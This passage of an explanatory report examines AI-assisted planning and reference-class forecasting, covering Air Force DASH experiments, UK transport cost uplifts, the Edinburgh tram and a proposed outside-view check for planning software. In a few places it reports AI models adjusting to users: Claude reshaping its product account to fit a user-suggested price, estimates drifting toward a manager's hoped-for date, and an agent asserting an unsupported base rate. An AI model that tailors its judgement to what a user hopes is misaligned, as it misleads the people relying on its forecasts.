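In an experiment for Harvard Business Review, more than 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and forecast the price after consulting either ChatGPT or their colleagues. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that those who used ChatGPT were more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate. Because the experiment compared two kinds of advice, colleagues may have caused part of the difference by making one another more cautious. In the studies of group estimates described earlier, discussion made people more optimistic, but they were estimating tasks for their own group.

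ChatGPT may have been optimistic because Nvidia's share price had risen so much, which was also the researchers' reason for choosing it. According to a summary of a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green, published by Princeton (2026), language models that rank shares by expected return rely heavily on past returns, and changing the prompt reduces this only a little. Models are also more optimistic when given a chart of past returns than when given a chart of prices.

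The same habit could make a model pessimistic about a schedule. If a project had slipped by two months in each of the past three years, a model that extrapolated from this record would forecast more delay. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's forecasts depend on whom they consult than that ChatGPT's advice would lead them to plan shorter schedules. Forecasting a share price also differs from planning because the forecasters don't do any of the work that determines the result.

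No published experiment appears to have given people a model's estimate for a whole project and then compared their forecasts with the outcome. If a manager mentions a hoped-for finish date, the model's estimate may move towards it, as prices did in the T-shirt experiment. The manager could then mistake the estimate for independent confirmation and become more confident.

### Battle plans in seconds

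Military planners are testing whether AI can write courses of action. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, mostly from private companies, built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of military staff on simulated problems. The Air Force reported that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

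The second and third experiments produced the most specific results:

| Experiment | AI tools | Military staff |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: choosing aircraft and weapons to strike targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3: planning a wider range of operations | Under a minute; 97% of plans viable for the best tool | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |

The plans in DASH 2 had subtle mistakes. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gives the example of tools failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, because staff make mistakes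 too. Henley also mentions a tool whose share of valid recommendations would have risen from 70% to more than 90% with one change to its algorithm, so a single flaw had spoiled many plans.

The DASH 3 figures come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force judged which plans were viable, and it has an interest in the project's success. The 97% is also the best tool's score, so luck may have raised it. Suppose six tools each produce viable plans 90% of the time, and the judges look at 20 plans from each. There is then a 95% chance that at least one tool scores 95% or higher. But this kind of luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%.

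The test conditions explain more of the gap. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says the organisers deliberately put the staff under pressure and outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but some problems involved ships or electronic signals. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents, and forgot or misremembered some details. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written parts for its software, and the reported planning time of under a minute presumably leaves out that work. The experiment therefore shows that a well-prepared tool can beat staff on unfamiliar problems, which do arise in war, but the gap may be much smaller in routine operations.

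DASH may also be weak evidence about language models. The Air Force did not name the companies in DASH 3, and the published accounts don't describe what kind of software each one used. Some of the tools may have contained language models, since Ohlund mentioned them when discussing the risk of invented facts. But a conventional program that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons could also produce thousands of options in an hour, as two of the companies' tools did in DASH 2.

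Another American project, Thunderforge, does use language models, and for much larger plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, gave Scale AI a contract to build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system combines language models with simulations and wargames, and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are to use it to develop campaigns and allocate resources (Defense One, 2025). Scale AI promises that its agents will always work under human oversight. No public test appears to show how much planning time Thunderforge saves or how good its plans are, so any figures for its benefits are still unverified claims by the vendor.

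### Would the timings hold?

A viable plan can still have an unrealistic timetable. Suppose a plan has bombers meet a tanker at 14:00 and reach their target at 15:00. A judge could approve it after checking that the tanker is within range, that the weapons suit the target and that the bombers are fast enough, without knowing how long refuelling usually takes. But if refuelling takes 40 minutes instead of 20, the bombers will arrive late, and the aircraft that were supposed to jam the enemy's radar may already have left.

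The published DASH results cover the speed, number and viability of the plans, but not how planned times compared with how long the same actions took. The simulation could not fully include weather, one of the most common causes of delay, so people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Even a full comparison with a simulation would test the timings only against the simulation designers' assumptions about how long things take and what the enemy will do.

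A judgement that a plan is viable also covers only what the plan includes. The 2003 plan to defeat the Iraqi army was viable, but the forecasts of the war's length and cost were wrong because the war continued for years after the army's defeat.

Quick drafting also has only a limited effect on how soon an operation can start. In the Air Force's framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If all the steps took equally long, generating the courses of action instantly would shorten the process by less than 8%.

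### More alternatives or less scrutiny?

Ohlund argues that fast planning lets a commander explore many options and keep several open. For example, a bomber can approach a target from different directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling and protection. Staff who have time for only three plans may never consider the best one. The same applies to civilian projects, where a manager could ask for ten ways to build a hospital instead of settling for the first.

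But the winner's curse also grows with the number of plans. Suppose the possible plans for an operation would take 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The commander picks the plan with the shortest forecast.

| Plans to choose from | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Average actual time | Overrun |
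|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 hours | 10.0 hours | 0% |
| 3 | 8.8 hours | 9.4 hours | 7% |
| 10 | 7.8 hours | 8.9 hours | 14% |
| 100 | 6.5 hours | 8.2 hours | 27% |

Having more plans to choose from makes the chosen operation faster. But its forecast time falls about twice as much as its actual time, so a commander who schedules other units around the forecast will more often find the operation running late. The benefit also depends on the plans being different. Ten plans from one tool may all rest on the same wrong assumption about refuelling, and choosing among them does not correct it.

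No experiment appears to have tested directly whether people check polished AI-written plans less carefully. Trust in the tools did grow during DASH 3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, began as a sceptic but came to see them as a good starting point. She described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", so she had evidently noticed flaws. But her trust was based on how good the plans looked rather than on seeing them work.

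Evidence from programming suggests that more AI output does not always lead to weaker checking. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers wrote more comments on each change after the firms began using agents. The programmers in METR's first trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions but still believed it had made them faster. Checking the work carefully evidently did not correct their sense of how long it took. Programmers can also run code and see it fail within minutes, while an error in a plan's timetable may go unnoticed until the plan is being carried out.

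Checking AI-generated plans can easily take longer than planning without the AI. A DASH 2 tool wrote ten plans in 8 seconds. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three plans of their own. Two companies' tools each produced 6,000 or more solutions in an hour, and checking one tool's solutions at the same rate would take at least 200 hours. An officer with little time could start with the assumptions that all the plans share, such as how long refuelling takes, because correcting one of them improves every plan.

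## What is reference-class forecasting, and does it work?

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for applying the outside view. The planner chooses a set of completed projects, called the reference class, and uses their results to correct the estimate for the new project.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates reference-class forecasting with a story from Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

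### Kahneman and Tversky's five steps

In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky set out a formal version of this correction, using the example of a publisher predicting a new book's sales.

1. Choose a reference class. The publisher could use books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hardback novels. A broad class supplies more data, but most of its books may have little in common with the new one.
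2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Suppose its books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Judge how predictable such cases are. The measure is r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

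corrected estimate = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

| r | Calculation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 + 0 × 8,000 | 4,000 copies |
| 0.5 | 4,000 + 0.5 × 8,000 | 8,000 copies |
| 1 | 4,000 + 1 × 8,000 | 12,000 copies |

A publisher who has kept records can calculate r from past predictions. Without records, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the publisher could pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If that share is p, r is roughly 2p − 1. A publisher who is right 80% of the time gets r = 0.6 and a corrected estimate of 8,800. This shortcut pulls the estimate too far towards the average. If predictions and sales both follow bell curves, being right about 80% of pairs implies an r of about 0.81, which gives a corrected estimate of about 10,500.

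Predictability (r) also determines how wide a forecast's range should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one book should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. At r = 0.4 it is 92% as wide, so a forecaster who knows a little about the specific book should be almost as uncertain as one who knows only the class.

These corrected estimates stay close to the average and will almost never predict a bestseller, which an expert might object to. Kahneman and Tversky accept this limitation because a forecaster with limited insight can catch a few bestsellers only by wrongly expecting many other books to be bestsellers too. They also say the correction suits only estimates that ignore uncertainty, such as an editor's prediction that a manuscript ranked in the top 5% will have sales in the top 5%. An editor who has already allowed for luck would be correcting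 twice. They had not tested the procedure systematically and presented it as a suggestion.

For project plans, the formula may correct only part of the planners' usual underestimate. Suppose similar projects took 20 months on average, although their planners had estimated 12. A new project that looks entirely typical also gets an estimate of 12 months. With r = 0.5, the formula raises this to 16, which is still four months too short, because it treats the low estimate as partial evidence that this project will be quicker than most. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting the percentage overrun instead of the duration or cost, as Kahneman and Tversky's own advice on choosing a class suggests. This also makes projects that use different technologies easier to compare.

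### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg's version predicts the overrun. An honest planner expects no overrun, but Flyvbjerg gives that forecast no weight, which means setting r to 0 in the formula. The past projects in the example overran by 67% on average, so an estimate of 12 months becomes 20. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller correction only if the planners had evidence that they estimate better than the past projects' planners did.

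The method also uses the whole distribution of past overruns. To find the uplift for a P80 budget, the planner sorts the overruns and takes the value that 80% of projects did not exceed.

Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which now holds Flyvbjerg's database, produced new uplifts for the department in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The rail uplifts come from 355 projects worldwide. They apply to the base cost, which excludes any allowance for risk, and depend on which of three successive business cases the project has reached. The last two columns show the results for a hypothetical light railway with a base cost of £500 million.

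| Business case | Mean uplift | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | P50 budget | P80 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline | 56% | 19% | 121% | £595 million | £1,105 million |
| Outline | 33% | 19% | 77% | £595 million | £885 million |
| Full | 30% | 19% | 60% | £595 million | £800 million |

Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But when a few projects overrun badly, the mean overrun is higher than the median, so P50 budgets are too low to cover the total cost. On these figures, if every railway received a P50 budget at the full business case, the railways would together cost about 9% more than their budgets. The true gap is probably larger, because Oxford Global Projects left out the highest and lowest 5% of results when calculating the means.

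The P50 uplift is the same at every stage, which surprised the consultancy. It suggests that the typical project's scope changes little and that planners stay close to their first estimate, while a minority of projects change a great deal. The early-stage figures deserve some caution. The P80 uplift is 61 percentage points higher at the strategic outline case than at the full case for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT and rolling stock. Such different projects are unlikely to produce the same increase independently, so the consultancy probably added a common allowance for early stages.

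The May 2024 edition of the official guidance, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), uses the mean uplifts for rail, and only to test whether a scheme's benefits would still justify its costs. The hypothetical railway would enter that test at £650 million at the full business case. Its budget would come from a separate assessment of the project's own risks, so the P50 and P80 budgets above are estimates based on past railways, not amounts the department would necessarily approve. The department's web page for the guidance, *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs*, says this edition has since been replaced, so a real business case would need the percentages from the newer one. The method remains in use, and the department's *TAG* optimism bias workbook provides the full curves.

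### Edinburgh's tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when Edinburgh was planning two tram lines. A committee of the Scottish Parliament had appointed the engineering firm Ove Arup to review the business case for Line 2. The promoter was Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), a company owned by the city council.

| Forecast for Line 2 | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
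| Base cost | | £255 million |
| TIE's estimate | Base cost plus 25% | about £320 million |
| Arup's P50 | Base cost plus 40% | £357 million |
| Arup's P80 | Base cost plus 57% | £400 million |

Arup concluded that TIE's estimate was optimistic. It thought its own figures were probably too low as well, because the 2004 uplifts assumed a full business case and Line 2 had not yet reached the outline stage.

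The final cost cannot show which forecast was best, because the city built a different line. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the city dropped one of the two planned lines and set a budget of £545 million for a route from the airport to Newhaven, due to open in 2011. A shorter line, from the airport to York Place, opened in 2014 at an estimated cost of £776 million, 42% more than the budget for the whole route. The Independent reports that the official inquiry raised the figure to £835.7 million after including borrowing, compensation and outstanding claims.

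The overrun fits Arup's warning that the tram's promoter was too optimistic, but the warning did not lead to a realistic budget. The Herald reported the inquiry's finding that TIE had underestimated the cost because it failed to follow the guidance on optimism bias in its business cases. The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry the recommendations* (2023) reports that Lord Hardie, the retired judge who led the inquiry, recommended that business cases for future light railways take account of optimism bias. When the city later planned an extension to Newhaven, its business case included £50 million for optimism bias.

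### Is it more accurate than other methods?

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method. Most of the comparisons favour it, but not all.

| Projects | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 420 public buildings in Turkey | Regression and a simple neural network | More accurate before the design stage, less accurate after it |
| A long bridge in China, with 30 others as the class | The original estimate | Closer to the final cost |
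| 110 transport projects in Iceland | The road authority's existing method | No clear reason to switch |
| Decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants | Traditional methods | Mixed, but better for planners who want a high level of certainty |
| One large public project in Denmark | None; the researcher followed the project over time | No improvement in the estimates |

The researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation draws a random cost for each part of a project, adds up the costs and repeats this thousands of times. Earned value management projects the final cost from progress and spending so far. If a project has completed half its work and spent 60% of its budget, a simple version forecasts a final cost of 120% of the budget.

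Reference-class forecasting was more accurate than both, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Its forecasts were also more stable, but this means little because a forecast made before work starts and never updated is bound to be stable. Cantarelli and colleagues say this test covered a single construction project, while the Department for Transport describes a database of 56. A second study by Batselier and Vanhoucke reached the same conclusion with 23 projects.

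The evidence from Britain is encouraging but indirect. One study of 107 projects found that British estimates made with reference classes were more accurate than American ones made with simulation. The two countries differ in their contracts, planning laws and builders, so the method may not explain the gap. The Department for Transport reported, in a note on research into British rail projects, that estimates rose by only 7% on average from one stage to another. It concluded that its uplifts and contingencies made the estimates reasonably accurate. To show that the uplifts were responsible, the department would need the same figure for similar projects from before 2004.

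A Hong Kong study, sometimes cited as further support, compared the overruns of 25 local road projects with those of 863 similar projects. The comparison helps establish a reference class but doesn't show whether forecasts improved once planners used it.

Many of these tests are also too easy. If the original estimates are usually too low, almost any increase will bring them closer to the final cost. A fairer test would compare reference-class forecasting with the fixed percentage that many planners already add for contingency. An Australian study of road projects did this and found that combining a reference class with a fixed contingency was more accurate than the contingency alone. Costing each identified risk separately was more accurate still, although the sample for that method was small. Cantarelli and colleagues also want researchers to track whether projects stay within their uplifted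 budgets.

Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference-class forecasts would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worth building, with no overall economic gain. Suppose a government is considering many dams, each expected to cost £100 million and bring benefits of £150 million. Dams overrun by 71% on average, according to the figures given earlier, so adding the average overrun raises each cost estimate to £171 million, and the government rejects them all. Yet about 65% of dams overrun by 50% or less and would have been worth building. If nobody can tell in advance which ones, rejecting them all is still right, because together they would lose money. Information that helped distinguish the good dams from the bad would be very valuable, but applying the same uplift to every dam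 makes no use of it.

The UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries raised a related objection, that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects (TransportXtra, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*, 2017). The Department for Transport's guidance partly addresses this by allowing lower uplifts for schemes with strong evidence, such as independent cost checks, and higher ones for unusually novel schemes.

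### Which projects belong in the class?

The reference class problem is that every project belongs to many classes, and their track records differ. Edinburgh's Line 2 could be classed as a railway, a British railway, a tram in an old city centre or the work of a newly founded company. The next table applies three sets of rail uplifts for the full business case to the line's base cost of £255 million.

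| Reference class | Completed projects | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail worldwide, 2004 data | 46 | £357 million | £400 million |
| Rail worldwide, 2020 data | 355 | £303 million | £408 million |
| British rail only, 2020 data | 18 | £286 million | £428 million |

The P80 budgets are close to one another, and TIE's estimate of £320 million is well below all of them. It is below the P50 from the 2004 data but above the other two P50s. So whether it was too low for a P50 depends on the reference class, at least if Line 2 had been ready for a full business case. With the 2020 uplifts for the strategic outline case, the P80 would have been £564 million.

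A narrower reference class is more relevant but contains fewer projects. In a study of 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate as researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but less reliable because fewer projects remained. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful results. Even with 20, a planner can be only about 90% confident that the true 80th percentile (P80) lies between the 13th and 19th smallest overruns, which may be far apart.

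The consultancy found no significant difference between the overruns of British and foreign railways and recommended combining the two groups. But the test included only 18 British projects, so it could have missed a large difference.

The data can be scarce or biased. For military operations, as described earlier, there is hardly any public data to build a reference class from. Elsewhere, companies may keep bad results secret, and planners may choose cases that make their own project look good. A database of completed projects also leaves out abandoned ones. If Kahneman's team had looked only at finished curricula, it would have expected to take seven to ten years but missed the 40% chance of never finishing.

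These problems are not a reason to forecast without a reference class, since the inside view ignores the record of past projects altogether. Planners can calculate the uplift from several reasonable classes and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the range of results is a fair measure of their uncertainty. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend setting clear criteria for inclusion and having an independent team apply the uplift. Other researchers give more weight to the most similar past projects. In one experiment this produced better forecasts than regression, but few researchers have tested it on real projects. It is also not known how much the results vary when different managers choose the class for the same project, which Cantarelli and colleagues suggest testing.

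### Projects without precedents

Some projects, such as the first commercial fusion power plant, seem to have no reference class. Researchers who have studied the likely cost of such a plant propose using other projects of similar novelty and complexity, which is possible because the method compares percentage overruns rather than costs. Flyvbjerg argues more broadly that few projects are as new as they seem. A city planning its first tram can use data from the many cities that have already built one, and the method should help most where local planners have no experience.

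Critics such as Peter Love object that past projects can reveal only known risks, not events nobody has thought of. The objection is partly wrong, because past overruns include the cost of many events that surprised the planners. But the past is a poor guide if the new project faces a kind of problem that no project in the class had. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

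### Do bigger budgets lead to bigger spending?

An uplift can change the cost it is meant to predict. If contractors know that a railway estimated at £500 million has a budget of £800 million, they have less reason to keep costs down, and local politicians may ask for better stations. To counter this, Flyvbjerg recommends tight contracts and continued pressure on costs. He and his colleagues on the Hong Kong study also propose holding the reserve at several levels of management, so that a project team can't easily draw on all of it.

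Large uplifts may also be politically unacceptable, so governments may settle for 20% to 30%. Cantarelli and colleagues worry that this could be too little to cover a serious overrun but enough to weaken discipline. An uplift of that size is below the P50 in the 2004 rail data, and above the P50 but far below the P80 in the 2020 data.

Promoters can also offset the correction by lowering their estimates in advance. A promoter who wants to present a railway as costing £100 million, and knows that the government will add 30%, can submit an estimate of £77 million. If the railway then costs £130 million, it enters the database with an overrun of 69%, which raises the uplift for future projects and gives the next promoter a reason to submit an even lower estimate.

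Reference-class forecasting works best when the people making the first estimate want it to be accurate. If they gain from a low estimate, adjusting it upward does not remove that incentive. Flyvbjerg argues that in such cases governments should also make forecasters bear the risk of their errors, have independent bodies review the forecasts, and consider penalties for people who repeatedly mislead.

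## How could outside-view checks be built into AI planning?

Reference-class forecasting works only if someone looks up similar past projects and applies the result even when it is unwelcome. Software could look up those projects every time a model writes a schedule, and record what people did with the result. No published trial appears to have tested a complete system like this on real projects, but researchers have tested several of its parts, some with disappointing results.

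A full check could have seven steps:

1. The model estimates the duration before anyone mentions a deadline, and software stores the estimate.
2. Software retrieves similar completed projects from a database, each with its original estimate and its outcome.
3. Ordinary code calculates a P50 and a P80 from their overrun ratios.
4. Software flags the date that the organisation wants to promise if it falls below a percentile fixed in advance.
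5. Anyone who wants to depart from the calculated dates gives a reason, and software stores both versions.
6. At each milestone, software updates the forecast to reflect progress so far.
7. When the project ends, software logs the outcome and refits the correction.

### One plan, step by step

Suppose a model estimates that a hospital's new booking system will take 10 months. The similar projects in the database had a median overrun ratio of 1.3, and 80% of them had a ratio of 1.9 or less. The P50 is therefore 10 × 1.3 = 13 months, and the P80 is 10 × 1.9 = 19 months. If the ratios follow a bell curve on a log scale, these two figures also determine the chance of finishing by any other date.

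| Date | Where it comes from | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | The model's estimate | 28% |
| 12 months | The hospital's deadline | 43% |
| 13 months | P50 | 50% |
| 19 months | P80 | 80% |

The flag has to apply to the promised date, because the model's own estimate always falls at the same percentile. Whether the estimate is 10 months or 30, finishing on time means a ratio of 1, which only 28% of these past projects achieved. A rule that flagged raw estimates below the P50 would therefore flag every plan, and people would soon ignore it. The hospital's 12 months, however, is a choice. If promised dates must reach the P50, someone has to move the date, cut the scope or give a reason.

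Suppose the project manager replies that the team already has a working payment module. Software can search for past projects that also began with a large piece finished. If there are 15, with a median ratio of 1.1, the P50 falls to 11 months and the manager can reasonably promise 12. If there are none, the manager can still insist on 12, but the log will contain both 12 and 13. After enough projects, the log will show whether such overrides made the forecasts better or worse.

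Work begins, and the first half, planned at 5 months, takes 8. That is a ratio of 1.6. Someone who keeps the original plan for the second half now expects 13 months in total, and someone who expects the same delay again predicts 16. Past projects can show which is closer. Suppose each half typically overran by 30%, and overruns in the two halves had a correlation of 0.5 on a log scale. The forecast ratio for the second half is then

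1.3 × (1.6 ÷ 1.3)^0.5 ≈ 1.44

This applies Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula to logs. The second half should take about 7.2 months, which makes the new P50 about 15 months. If the second half has the same proportional uncertainty as the whole project had at the start, the new P80 is about 18.5 months. The delay has raised the P50 by two months, but the P80 has fallen slightly because the first 8 months are no longer uncertain.

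### Two corrections for one bias

The ratio of 1.3 measures how far past projects overran the estimates of the people who planned them, so it may not fit the model's estimates. If software has logged the model's earlier plans and their outcomes, it can base the correction on the model's own errors instead. If those plans had a median ratio of 1.1, for example, the 10-month estimate would become 11 months rather than 13.

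Applying both corrections corrects the same error twice, because both ratios measure the gap between a first estimate and the outcome. A cautious manager who applied both to a 10-month estimate would promise 14.3 months (10 × 1.3 × 1.1). The double counting is worst when the model has exactly the same bias as the human planners. Each correction alone then gives 13 months, and the two together give 16.9.

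Software can apply one correction after another only if it fits the second to estimates that already include the first. In this example, the ratio calculated from the model's forecasts after the 1.3 uplift would be 1.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.85. Multiplying 13 months by 0.85 gives about 11 months.

When the log is short, a mixture of the two corrections is better than either one. Suppose the logs of single projects' ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, as in the worked case, and that planners' typical ratios differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale. The best weight for the model's own record of n projects is then

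weight = 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.45² ÷ n)

With five finished projects, the model's record gets half the weight and the P50 is about 12 months. With twenty, it gets 80% of the weight and the P50 is 11.4 months.

### Keeping the deadline out of the prompt

In the anchoring experiments described earlier, uninformative numbers moved the estimates of both people and models, which is why it helps to store an estimate before the model sees a deadline. The size of the effect is hard to predict, so no standard correction could remove a deadline's influence afterwards. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that higher anchors generally raised the estimates of six small, older models, but by very different amounts, and one model's estimates sometimes fell instead.

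Warning the model about anchoring may not work either. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of 2024. One prompt was meant to counter anchoring, but the models were about as accurate without it. This is weak evidence because the researchers did not plant misleading numbers in the questions for the models to anchor on.

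The form of the question matters too. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, asked some software professionals how many hours a job would take and others how much of it they could complete in a given number of hours. The second question led to much lower estimates of the same work. "What can we launch by March?" is a question of this second kind, so a planning tool should turn it into the first kind before passing it to a model. (Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models.)

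A deadline is still useful for predicting the completion date, as the Waterloo computer assignment showed. The model can see the deadline after software has stored its first estimate, and then make a second one. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the deadline changed the model's prediction, and somebody can compare that with how much deadlines changed the completion dates of past projects.

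### Recalling a base rate or receiving one

A simple way to request the outside view is to prompt for a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, prompts a forecasting agent to establish the typical outcome for the relevant reference class before considering the specifics. There is little evidence that such prompts help.

Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and told it to adjust from there. It improved the average Brier score by 0.016, when the models' scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. This improvement was statistically significant in a simple test, even after correcting for the number of prompts. But that test treated every forecast as independent, although all four models answered the same questions. The main analysis, which accounted for this, estimated an improvement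 of 0.011 that was not statistically significant.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models and combined the base-rate prompt with an instruction to think step by step. They reused the questions on which the base-rate prompt had first looked promising, which should have favoured the combination, but it made no difference.

One prompt told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from a prior probability and revising it with each piece of evidence. This made the average score worse by 0.030. The forecasts were 20 percentage points away from 50% on average, compared with 13 for the plain prompt, so the models had apparently become more confident without being better informed.

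Both prompts relied on the model to recall the base rate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps before answering a yes-or-no question. For questions such as whether a share price would be higher by a certain date, the agent also received the historical rate for that type of question. This had a negligible effect, which Murphy attributes to the agent finding better data through its searches. For questions from prediction markets, the agent received the current market price, which substantially improved its forecasts.

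Supplied numbers seem to help most when they contain information the agent could not have found itself. An organisation's record of its own finished projects is usually private, so it should help more than a published base rate did. This is an inference from questions about public events, since neither study tested estimates of how long a project would take.

### Finding comparable cases

The surgery study described earlier is the best evidence that real cases improve forecasts of duration. In that study, small models did much better with the hospital's records than without them.

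For software work, the results are weaker. Maha, Rahman and Roy (2026), in *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, gave a small model the two to four past tickets whose text most resembled each new ticket. Across 23 projects, its errors were not significantly smaller than those of four older methods. On one project, it missed by an average of 2.44 story points, against 2.72 for the best older method. On another, it missed by 4.66, against 3.99. The study did not compare the model with and without the past tickets, so we can't tell whether they helped. The tickets also recorded the teams' estimates rather than the time the work took.

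The results may be weak because requests that sound alike can involve very different amounts of work. In one of the researchers' examples, the new ticket asked for an update to the software spring-data-hadoop. The three closest past tickets were about updating the same software, but their scores were 8, 3 and 1.

Shetty and colleagues gave models the same five examples for every ticket in a project, and the examples raised the models' rank correlations. They may have helped by showing the models the team's scale rather than by resembling the new ticket. Examples that stated only which of two tickets was bigger also improved the estimates, so such comparisons could suit a team that has never recorded scores.

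People have trouble choosing comparisons too. Jørgensen found in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort* that estimating one task by comparing it with another can bias judgements of how similar the tasks are and make the estimates too optimistic. A planning database should therefore match projects on features associated with past overruns, such as size, stage of design or number of suppliers, and rely less on similar wording.

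#### Invented classes

Without a database, a model may make up a reference class. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent noted that attempts to rename places usually fail, gave a base rate below 1% and estimated the chance at 5%. Murphy's summary of the run lists no cases to support that rate. At the next step, the agent read that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and raised its estimate to 65%.

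The agent's final forecast was 28%, and the website did not make the change in time. The low base rate had correctly suggested that the change was unlikely, but the agent abandoned it after a single search. Across five runs on this question, the final forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

A planning tool can prevent invented cases by accepting only projects recorded in the database, and it can leave the arithmetic to code. Shetty and colleagues cite research on programming in which retrieving real references reduced the number that models made up. The model can still suggest which kinds of project to search for. A wrong suggestion there does less harm because anyone can inspect the resulting list.

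#### Classes chosen to suit the plan

Real cases can also mislead if the person or model choosing them wants a short schedule. Suppose the hospital's booking system has ten plausible reference classes, each with 20 projects and a true P80 ratio of 1.9. With so few projects, the measured P80 will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will typically be about 1.5. A manager who picks that class can report a P80 of 15 months, although the true chance of finishing by then is only a little over 60%.

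Choosing a reference class after seeing the overrun ratios leads to the same winner's curse as choosing among bids. An organisation can avoid this by writing down the matching rules before anyone sees the ratios. If several classes seem reasonable, software can show all of them.

### How much do the details add?

Step 5 lets people depart from the historical figures, which is worthwhile only if the details of a case improve the forecast. In the study of SWE-bench Pro tasks described earlier, each model's overall success rate was a better forecast than its estimates for individual tasks, so the details did not help.

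*rTaste* (2026) reports the opposite for research. AI agents designed experiments and forecast specific results before running them. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 of a base rate taken from experiments on other topics, so the details were useful in this case. But designing the experiments gave the agents no measurable advantage, since a model that read only the written plans forecast about as well. The average of six such readers scored 0.179. An organisation could therefore ask several models that did not write a plan to judge whether a departure from the base rate is justified.

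A persuasive reason is not enough to justify departing from the outside view. In the T-shirt experiment, Claude changed its account of the product to fit whatever price the user suggested. A reason is more credible if it leads to a narrower set of past cases, as the payment module did. The fault-finding reviewers discussed earlier could look for weaknesses in the reason, although they mostly lowered confidence in good and bad work alike.

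### Updating at milestones

Forecasts improve as evidence arrives. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events at successive dates, using only news published by each date. With search tools, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 for forecasts made early in an event's life to 0.606 for those made late. (These scores are high because many of the questions had several possible answers.) Most of the improvement came at dates when the models recorded more new evidence. Without search tools, the scores stayed flat.

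That supports updating a forecast after an event such as a completed milestone, rather than every week. Ye and colleagues also tested a notebook that carried each model's earlier assessment forward. It cut the typical cost of research by 24% but improved the forecasts of only six of the 12 models. A fresh estimate may therefore be as good as a revised one, and comparing the two would show whether the old forecast is anchoring the new one.

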